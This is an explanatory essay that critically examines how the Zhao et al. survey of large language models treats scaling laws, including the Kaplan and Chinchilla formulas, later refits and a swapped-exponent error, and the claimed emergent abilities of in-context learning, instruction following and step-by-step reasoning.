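# Scaling laws and emergent abilities in "A Survey of Large Language Models" by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues

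## What is the survey, and when were its passages on scale written?

*A Survey of Large Language Models* is a review article about the technology behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Its lead author, Wayne Xin Zhao, is a professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence of Renmin University of China in Beijing. He wrote it with more than twenty co-authors. They first posted it on arXiv, a public preprint server, on 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, and have revised it many times since. In 2026 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* accepted a rewritten version.

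Most of the survey is about how people build, adapt, use and test large language models. Only a few pages deal directly with how language models change as they get bigger, but the subject matters to the whole survey. According to the arXiv abstract, researchers coined the term "large language model" to distinguish models by size, and models above a certain size show abilities that smaller ones lack. If that second claim is wrong or only partly right, the term "large" is less precise than it seems.

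### The basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. It processes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

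*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, journal version) divides the history of language models into four stages. The statistical models of the 1990s used word counts to predict each word from the few words before it. Neural language models replaced those counts with neural networks. Pre-trained models such as BERT came next. They learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, then needed further training, called fine-tuning, for each task. The fourth stage is the large language model, or LLM. GPT-3, an early example with 175 billion parameters, could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, which its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, could not do.

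Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a model's size usually means the number of parameters, written N. Training sets their values. The network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter to make that token slightly more likely. The number of tokens in the training text is written D.

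The measure of how well this is going is the loss, the average error of next-token prediction. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before t),

where the sum runs over every position in the text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the sum; at one tenth it adds 2.30. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. Lower is better. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token.

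Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, because each of the N parameters takes part in roughly two operations for each of the D tokens when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The largest version of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, is smaller, with 65 billion parameters, but it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, over 70% more than GPT-3. "Scale" can therefore mean size, data or compute, and a statement about one need not hold for the others.

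A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, amount of training data or compute. Developers fit it on small models and use it to estimate how well a much larger one will perform before they pay to train it.

An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that extrapolation from the smaller models does not predict. Test scores typically stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

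Scaling laws describe progress as smooth and predictable, while emergence is by definition unforeseen. The survey covers both within a few pages of its background chapter, so its authors had to reconcile them.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

According to a closing note in the arXiv version, the survey grew out of a research team's discussion meeting and was meant as a readable report on recent progress for the team's own members. Zhao and colleagues finished the first draft on 13 March 2023 and released it on 31 March. The stated audience has since widened to researchers and engineers in general.

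The survey is largely the work of Renmin University. The journal version lists 23 authors, and 22 of them give an address there. The other is Jian-Yun Nie of the Université de Montréal. Students did much of the later work, and the closing note thanks individual volunteers for experiments and for single tips on wording prompts.

The arXiv version has four main subjects. Pre-training is the first, long phase of learning from raw text. Adaptation is the further training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. Utilization is getting good results from a trained model, mainly through the wording of the input, and evaluation is testing what the model can do. The journal version has the same four subjects but calls the second post-training. The passages on scale are in the background chapter, which comes before the four parts.

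The preface to a Chinese textbook that grew out of the survey, *大语言模型* ("Large Language Models") by 赵 (Zhao), 李 and colleagues, helps explain why a university group would put so much effort into a review. They write that OpenAI has disclosed few technical details since GPT-3. Training a good model with about ten billion parameters takes at least a hundred or so high-end graphics processors, and studying the training process properly takes about a thousand. Few academic teams have that many, so most researchers cannot learn by doing. They can, however, collect and organize what others have published.

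The survey's account of scaling laws and emergent abilities synthesizes other people's measurements, many of them from OpenAI and Google, the companies that trained the models. From June 2023 onwards, Zhao and colleagues added their own experiments to the arXiv version, on instruction tuning, prompts and the comparison of existing models. They say that a shortage of computing power limited these experiments to small models or a few comparisons. The experiments could not settle what happens at 100 billion parameters, so the reliability of the passages on scale depends on the cited papers and on how well Zhao and colleagues interpreted them.

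Many people have relied on that reading. In *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs*, written for the company Zeta Alpha, Parisot and Zavrel (2024) ranked the AI papers of 2023 by citations. The survey came ninth, with 2,275 citations on Google Scholar as of 20 September 2024, and was the only literature review in the top ten. The count is surely higher now. It is hard to tell from citations which pages people used, and many of those 2,275 papers probably cite the survey only as a general reference for the term "large language model".

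### The history of the arXiv version

The arXiv version of "A Survey of Large Language Models" ends with a log of its updates. The entries below come from the log in the eighteenth version (v18), which dates from March 2026. They leave out minor corrections and the small updates of spring 2023 that were unrelated to scale.

| Date | What the authors logged |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | First release |
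| 24 April 2023 | A discussion of scaling laws; explanations about model sizes for emergent abilities |
| 29 June 2023 | Major revision: the evolution of OpenAI's GPT models, new experiments, advice on prompts |
| 10 September 2023 | Major revision: newer models, text generation methods, evaluation |
| 23 November 2023 | Major revision, with more on scaling laws and on how emergent abilities relate to them |
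| 25 September 2024 | Newer models, data selection, alternative architectures, agents, hallucination |
| 11 March 2025 | Models that reason at length before they answer |
| 27 February 2026 | Newer models in one figure |

The entry for 24 April 2023, a little over three weeks after the first release, suggests that the survey discussed emergence before scaling laws. Zhao and colleagues added explanations to the existing text on emergence, while the discussion of scaling laws was new. They tried to reconcile the two ideas seven months later, in November, when researchers were already disputing whether emergence is real.

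The log has no entry for either topic after November 2023. Such logs are not complete records of changes, and this one has seventeen entries for eighteen versions, so the lack of a later entry proves little by itself. But the text also suggests that the passages were not revised after that date. The newest works cited in the passage on emergence date from 2023. The concluding chapter still refers to "the most recent GPT-4 Turbo", a model from that November, and the closing note still describes the version of 23 November 2023 as the latest.

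Version 18 of the survey is dated March 2026, but the only change logged for that year is an updated figure. Its passages on scaling laws and emergence reflect the state of the discussion in late 2023. This is harder to notice because other chapters gained newer material in 2024 and 2025. For example, a part near the end on lengthy reasoning covers models that improve by using more computation on each answer. That is a further kind of scaling, but the authors logged no change to the older pages on scale when they added it.

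### The journal version and the books

The group wrote a second version of the survey while the arXiv text remained unchanged. *Frontiers of Computer Science* received the manuscript on 14 February 2026 and accepted it on 17 March. Zhao and colleagues call it an updated and refined version of the arXiv article, with content and presentation "substantially revised" to suit a journal and to reflect the current state of the field. The arXiv version had reached 83 pages of main text and more than 900 references by its thirteenth revision, in November 2023. The journal version is meant as a concise review and is much shorter, with one paragraph each on scaling laws and the abilities of LLMs.

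The survey's size threshold for large models fell between versions. The arXiv version concentrates on models with more than ten billion parameters, while the journal version includes any with at least several billion and notes that there is no accepted threshold. A model that was too small for the survey in 2023 could count as large in 2026, so "small" and "large" may not mean the same thing in both versions.

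Zhao's group published a Chinese translation of the tenth arXiv version in August 2023 and started on a separate Chinese textbook at the end of that December, a month after the November revision. The textbook's preface is dated 31 March 2024, exactly a year after the survey's first release. Zhao and colleagues say they heavily reorganised the material for advanced undergraduates and new graduate students who already know some deep learning. The background chapter still has a section on scaling laws followed by one on emergent abilities, which ends by discussing how the two are related, much as the arXiv text does.

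Springer followed with a 466-page English book, *Large Language Models*, on 2 February 2026. Zhao, Zhou and Li wrote it with Tianyi Tang and Ji-Rong Wen, and the same five people wrote the Chinese book. The English book is apparently a translation of the Chinese one. According to the publisher's description, an AI system produced the first English text and people then revised it throughout. The 2026 publication date is therefore weak evidence that the chapters on scale reflect the thinking of that year.

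The survey therefore has two current versions under one title, one on arXiv and one in the journal. The group logged its last change to the arXiv version thirteen days after the journal received the new manuscript, but did not add the new paragraphs to it. The authors do not explain why, though lack of time seems likelier than a wish to maintain two opinions. Anyone who cites the survey for a claim about scale needs to say which version they mean, because only the arXiv version still uses the term "emergent abilities".

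## What does the survey say about scaling laws, and is it right?

The arXiv version of the survey presents two scaling laws for Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all LLMs. OpenAI researchers published one in 2020 and Google DeepMind researchers the other in 2022, and the two laws imply different ways of allocating training compute. The survey reports both fairly accurately, apart from a formula in which two exponents are swapped. The constants it quotes for the later law are a bigger problem, because they come from a faulty fit that other researchers corrected in 2024.

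### The KM scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers on web text and found that simple power laws fit their losses closely. The survey calls the result the KM scaling law, after the two lead authors. A footnote explains that Kaplan's team had not trained a model according to the law, so there was no model to name it after. The law consists of three formulas:

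L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050, with C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸

L is the loss in nats, N is the model size, D is the number of training tokens and C is the training compute. N excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. C is measured in petaflop/s-days, which the survey misprints as "FP-days". One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls as each of N, D and C grows. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants, the values at which each formula gives a loss of 1. They depend on how the tokenizer divides up text, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

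The first formula gives a loss of 2.38 nats for a model with one billion parameters and 1.99 for one with ten billion. Any tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Ten times more data multiplies it by 0.80, and ten times more compute by 0.89. These factors cannot simply be combined, because each formula assumes that nothing else limits the model's performance. The formula for N, for example, applies to models trained to convergence on plenty of data.

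The survey's ninth and thirteenth versions say that Kaplan's models ranged from "768M" to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model had 768 parameters, as the eighteenth version correctly says. The misprint made the largest model look about twice the size of the smallest, when it was about two million times the size. This may be why Zhao and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had varied model size over a larger range. DeepMind's models were bigger, but the largest was only about 230 times the size of the smallest.

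### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They put size and data into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The survey gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The term with A is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the term with B is the extra loss from finite training data. The KM formulas have no such term for irreducible loss, so they predict that loss eventually approaches zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves would have to flatten at some point.

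DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. To test the new law, Hoffmann's team spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, which is a quarter of the size but had more than four times the data. With the survey's constants, the formula gives these predictions:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | A / N^α | B / D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
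| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the loss by 0.031 nats and the additional data lowers it by 0.088, so Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla did score better, with 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

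### The best split of compute and the swapped exponents

The formula also gives the best division of a fixed compute budget between size and data. Since C = 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C / 6N, so the quantity to minimise is

A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition

αA / N^α = βB / D^β.

Substituting D = C / 6N and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = G⁻¹ × (C/6)^b,

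where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent for model size has the data exponent β in its numerator because a smaller β leaves less of any new compute for size. If β is small, the data term falls slowly, and it takes a lot of extra data to keep it in balance with the size term. More of the new compute then has to go to data.

Hoffmann and colleagues print the same result. The survey swaps the exponents, giving a = α/(α+β) and b = β/(α+β), in its ninth, thirteenth and eighteenth versions, so the error has lasted from April 2023 to March 2026. With the survey's constants, the correct values are a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ 0.55. A tenfold increase in compute should therefore go into a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much data, but the survey's formulas reverse these two numbers.

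The survey's conclusion that model size and data should grow at about the same rate still holds despite the swap, because both exponents are close to one half. But the formula is not safe to use as printed, because a small change in an exponent has a large effect when the base is around 10²³. Hoffmann estimates Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10²³ operations. For that budget, the correct exponents give an optimal model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens, while the swapped exponents, with the same G, give 5.4 trillion parameters and only 18 billion tokens.

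The error has already spread to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025), which has the same swapped exponents and the same "768M" in its section on the two laws. It also uses the name "KM scaling law" and credits Zhao and colleagues with the name. Matarazzo and Torlone probably took the formulas from Zhao's survey without checking them against Hoffmann's paper.

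### Where the constants come from

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute, giving a = 0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and found the lowest point of the resulting curve, giving a = 0.49. Third, they fitted the formula for L(N, D) to all the final losses, giving a = 0.46. The survey's constants come from the third method, whose estimate differed most from the other two.

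Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their best fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so *a* is about 0.51.

They found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann's paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The optimiser, the algorithm that searched for the best constants, also stopped too early because DeepMind's code averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave such a narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu estimates that justifying that range would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

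Different constants lead to quite different models for Gopher's budget, even with the exponents in the right place:

| Constants | Best model size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quoted in the survey | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The optimal model under the refitted formula is very close to the Chinchilla model that DeepMind built, which has 70 billion parameters and used 20 training tokens per parameter. The formula also predicts a smaller advantage over Gopher, with a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. The refitted constants are the better choice for calculations with the Chinchilla law, but they are still uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself.

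The survey's eighteenth version appeared almost two years after the refit but still has the old constants. They match what Hoffmann and colleagues published, so they are outdated rather than misquoted.

### Why the two laws disagree

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues take this to mean that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and train on only 1.8 times as much data. They tested this by training two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size under Kaplan's law, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the best size under their own. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

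The survey reports that the scaling laws conflict but does not explain why. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the conflict to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for lowering it in every run, even short ones.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation with more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time:

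| Set-up | Exponent a for model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84–0.86 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50–0.52 |

The copy starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result, before a correction for batch size (the amount of text processed per step), was 0.88. Kaplan's team had left the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token, out of their compute estimates. This made little difference for large models but missed about 90% of the compute for the smallest. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, was so long that small models needed extra data just to get through it. As a result, the best model size looked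 too small at low compute budgets and seemed to grow too fast as the budget increased. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length, the correction that Hoffmann had thought essential, changed very little.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents more simply. They took the Chinchilla formula, counted parameters without embeddings, as Kaplan had, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent came out at 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with Besiroglu's. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

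In Porian's experiments, the counting accounts for less than half of the gap, while Pearce and Song treat it as the main cause. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected 0.73, while Porian's team started from the raw 0.88. Both papers support Chinchilla over Kaplan and find that learning-rate decay matters little.

Later work has mostly upheld the practical advice but questioned the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the compute-optimal guidance. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the method with fixed compute budgets, so further corrections may follow the refit. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of more data is the same for every model size, whereas Kaplan's combined formula lets model size (N) and data (D) interact. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's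 exponents but restores this interaction, which in one comparison cut the error in predicting larger models from 1.48 to 0.47.

Even a perfectly accurate Chinchilla law would have a narrow use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. The survey's table of models includes examples from 2023, such as Skywork, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, or about 246 per parameter.

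### Predictable scaling and task results

Since November 2023, the arXiv version has followed the formulas with two points about their use. The first is predictable scaling, which also lets developers test ideas cheaply on small models before a large run they can afford only once.

The survey adds that scaling has diminishing returns. With the constants it gives, ten times more compute, split optimally between model size and data, removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. At Gopher's compute budget, that would lower the loss from 1.93 to 1.86. Zhao and colleagues still consider larger models promising, because OpenAI researchers found that a model's internal representations can keep improving even when the loss is close to its floor.

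Zhao and colleagues are more worried about running out of public text, and suggest repeating or augmenting data as possible remedies. Their worry is reasonable, since Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion training tokens, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla used.

The survey could have said more about the limits of such predictions. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, reviewed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate. Only 13 of the papers trained models with more than two billion parameters, and only 19 provided their analysis code. The uncertainty in Besiroglu's refit grows quickly with the compute budget, and at 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

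The survey also discusses whether scaling laws can predict how well a model does on particular tasks. Scaling laws predict loss, but users care whether a model can write working code or answer a question correctly. Lower loss usually comes with better results, and OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities, including coding, from smaller models. But the survey warns that the link is unreliable, because on some tasks results get worse as the loss falls, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. As part of its account of emergence, the survey also says that scaling laws cannot predict some abilities at all.

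The link between loss and task performance can be uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, equally well on two and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Some of those four results may be noise, and a comparison of two models cannot establish inverse scaling, but nobody could have predicted them from the loss formula.

### The journal version

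The journal version replaces all of this with one paragraph and one general formula:

L(X) = C_X × X^(−α_X), where X is N, D or C.

C_X is a constant here, not compute. This is the KM law in different notation, since (N_c / N)^0.076 is the same as N_c^0.076 × N^(−0.076). Zhao and colleagues cite both Kaplan and Hoffmann for it, which is a little misleading because Hoffmann's formula includes a floor on the loss and combines model size and data.

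The rest of the paragraph explains in words that early laws favoured larger models, that later work recommended a more balanced split between model size and data, and that even fairly small models improve a lot with large amounts of good data. The allocation equation and its swapped exponents are gone, as are the fitted constants and the warning about inverse scaling. These cuts are sensible for a short review, although readers can no longer calculate anything from the paragraph.

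The paragraph also has new material on test-time scaling, the use of more computation on each answer. It attributes a shift in research towards this approach to rising costs and a shortage of high-quality text, and cites the reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. N, D and C in the older formulas don't cover that computation, and the journal version offers no formula for it.

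## Which abilities does the survey call emergent, and what does it build on them?

The arXiv version of the survey names three emergent abilities: in-context learning, instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. It puts the threshold for the last two at roughly 60 billion parameters. Most of its figures match the papers it cites, but these are the model sizes researchers happened to test. By 2024, some models with 1.5 billion parameters did as well as the much larger early models on the same benchmarks.

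### The definition

Zhao and colleagues took their definition of emergent abilities from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a review of earlier results, written mostly at Google. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when "smaller models" lack it and "larger models" have it. Zhao and colleagues put the definition in quotation marks but change the wording to "the abilities that are not present in small models but arise in large models".

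The change matters because "smaller" and "larger" compare two models, while "small" and "large" sort models into two kinds. With the first pair, an ability can emerge at any size. Wei's list includes a technique for adding eight-digit numbers, in which the model writes out intermediate results. It starts to help at 40 million parameters, about an eighth of the size of BERT, the survey's usual example of a small model. The survey, however, uses emergence to sort models into two kinds, and calls it one of the most prominent features that set LLMs apart from earlier models. Wei's team is partly responsible, since their introduction also uses "large-scale models" once. The journal version goes back to "smaller" and "larger".

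Both texts identify emergence by a sudden rise from near-chance scores. Wei and colleagues compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and the survey repeats the analogy. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, credits Wei's paper with making the comparison "concrete and rigorous". That seems too generous, because physicists can specify the temperature and pressure at which water freezes, while Wei's team say that the scale at which an ability appears depends on data quality and other factors. They do not claim that any specific scale is necessary.

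Wei's table has 23 entries, with thresholds from 40 million to 540 billion parameters. Ten are tasks or groups of tasks that a model attempts after seeing a few examples, such as three-digit addition or spotting toxic comments. The other 13 are techniques, and a technique counts as emergent if it does nothing or does harm until the model is large enough. Zhao and colleagues prefer general abilities that help with many tasks. Wei lists two of their abilities, instruction following and chain-of-thought prompting, as techniques, but does not list the third, in-context learning. Wei uses in-context learning to test models and counts the individual tasks as emergent. Zhao and colleagues count the testing method itself as an ability, which may be why they give no single threshold for it.

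### In-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the input, which GPT-3 had but GPT-2 lacked. According to the survey, the model size needed for this ability depends on the task. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 could already add and subtract three-digit numbers, while even the full model did poorly on questions in Persian.

The 13 billion figure matches Wei's table. The Persian example is less well supported, because Wei's text lists Persian question answering among the tasks where performance jumps at around the same scale as arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues may have inferred GPT-3's failure from the accompanying chart. A clearer case from the same paper is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example in the prompt, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at full size. OpenAI's researchers suspected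 that its architecture was the cause, but PaLM, a Google model of the same general type, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

The survey's chapter on prompting reports that small models can become good at in-context learning if developers train them on suitable tasks. It also distinguishes between recognising a familiar task from the examples, which is possible with only 350 million parameters, and learning a new task from them, which takes at least 66 billion. The size at which in-context learning emerges therefore differs by a factor of almost 200, depending on which ability is meant. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels suggest why this distinction is useful, since small models tend to ignore the labels and rely on what they already know, while larger ones can follow them.

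### Instruction following

The main evidence here comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021). They fine-tuned five sizes of LaMDA-PT, a Google language model, on about 40 tasks described in words, then tested the models on kinds of task left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved the results at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning the training tasks used up all the capacity of the smaller models.

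The survey correctly reports a gain at 68 billion parameters but not at 8 billion or below. But Google tested nothing in between, so the threshold for LaMDA-PT could be almost anywhere in that range. In the emergence paper, Wei and colleagues note that another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, called T5. The survey cites that team in the same paragraph and lists its model, T0, at 11 billion parameters, but doesn't point out that this undercuts the threshold.

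The survey also says that PaLM needs at least 62 billion parameters to do well across four benchmarks, though a much smaller size might be enough for some tasks, such as MMLU. PaLM comes in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so "at least 62 billion" means only that 8 billion was not enough.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The survey says that chain-of-thought prompting helps LaMDA and PaLM on arithmetic above 60 billion parameters, and more clearly above 100 billion. Its source is Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models eight worked examples, either with just the answers or with the reasoning steps written out. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems:

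| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei's team put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their data fit the survey's figure of 60 billion better. The gain grows with size within each model family, but the family matters at least as much, since PaLM gains 20 points at 62 billion parameters and LaMDA gains only 8 at 137 billion.

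The threshold is also much less clear on other tests. On the paper's four other arithmetic sets, PaLM gains between 1.5 and 4.3 points at 8 billion parameters, and loses points on two of them at 62 billion. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, the 8-billion-parameter model improves from 55.1% to 75.2%. The survey's pattern holds for LaMDA on four of the five arithmetic sets, but for PaLM only on GSM8K.

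The survey is also inconsistent about the number. Its chapter on prompting cites the same paper for a threshold of "10B or more". UL2, with 20 billion parameters, is the only model in that paper known to have between 10 and 60 billion, and writing out the steps raised its GSM8K score by 0.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues concede most of this in a footnote. They say that the critical size is hard to determine and may vary between models and tasks, and that researchers often test very few sizes of a given model, such as PaLM. This fair warning deserves more prominence, because the figures in the main text are easy to quote without it.

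### What the survey builds on the list

Emergence is prominent in the arXiv version's abstract, index terms and introduction. "Emergent Abilities" is the second of six index terms, and emergent abilities are the first of three differences the introduction lists between LLMs and earlier pre-trained models. The other two are the use of prompts as the main way to work with a model and the blurring of the line between research and engineering. Zhao and colleagues call emergent abilities key to performance on complex tasks.

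The survey also connects emergence to how models are prompted and tuned. Under "ability eliciting", it explains that suitable prompts or instruction tuning can bring out abilities that a model has after pre-training but may not show on a given task. These methods may not have the same effect on small models, it adds. If that is right, much of the survey's practical advice applies only to models above a certain size.

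That size is hard to reconcile with the survey's cut-off of ten billion parameters for an LLM. Zhao and colleagues call the cut-off a slightly loose definition and say that capability also depends on data and compute. Of the 28 openly available models in their main table, 17 have 20 billion parameters or fewer. Going by the survey's figures for LaMDA and PaLM, most of the 28 would be too small to benefit from instruction tuning or chain-of-thought prompting, but they still count as LLMs. In a footnote to the introduction, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that emergent abilities may not occur in some LLMs and that an LLM is not necessarily more capable than a small model. Emergence therefore can't define the category, though it may still describe many of the models in it.

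Zhao's group leaves open why the abilities appear. In the introduction, they call it mysterious that the abilities occur in large models and not in smaller ones. In the ninth version, from April 2023, they also discussed this at length in the conclusion. They named the same three abilities, gave ten billion parameters as an example of a critical size, and suggested that theories of phase transitions or complex systems might help. The conclusion of the eighteenth version contains none of this. There they ask which behaviours of large models researchers can infer from small ones and which they cannot, a better question because it does not assume the answer. They probably made the change in November 2023, when the update log records a revision of the conclusion.

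### The same abilities in compressed models

Zhao and others in the group also tested whether the three abilities survive quantization, in *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes each one less precise but leaves the number of parameters unchanged.

They used LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters and compared 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits per parameter. MMLU and BBH, a collection of tasks that earlier models had found hard, served as tests of in-context learning. GSM8K tested step-by-step reasoning. For instruction following, GPT-3.5 graded answers to 80 questions side by side with its own. The results for the 30-billion model were:

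| Bits per parameter | MMLU, five examples (%) | BBH, three examples (%) | GSM8K (%) | Instruction score relative to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58.4 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

Storing each parameter in four bits preserves all three abilities, but at two bits they largely collapse. The 65-billion-parameter model does no better at two bits, scoring 0.8% on GSM8K against 48.5% at four. A large parameter count is thus not enough for these abilities. But two-bit storage also badly damages ordinary next-word prediction, so the experiment does not show that emergent abilities are unusually sensitive to it.

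Liu and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning at two bits requires a large model, because the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters score zero on GSM8K and the one with 30 billion scores 0.2%, a handful of correct answers at most. They add that the 30-billion model wrote a sensible chain of steps in an example they examined, but this is weak evidence for a threshold.

The uncompressed models are more informative about size. Given worked examples, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 13.1% on GSM8K, almost as high as LaMDA with 137 billion. Liu's team also found that a small model can do very well on their instruction test. In a footnote, they say that there is no consensus on whether emergent abilities exist and that small models can have some of them after special adaptation. They kept the term anyway to stress how well LLMs perform.

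### Later small models

In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues name Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a small model that matches early LLMs. Published scores support this. The MMLU scores for the small models below come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The GSM8K score for Qwen2-1.5B, the direct predecessor of Qwen2.5-1.5B, comes from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024).

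| Test | Early large model | Score (%) | Later small model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gopher, 280 billion | 60.0 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 67.6 | Ministral 3 3B (December 2025) | 70.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, 175 billion | 46.9 | Qwen2-1.5B | 58.5 |
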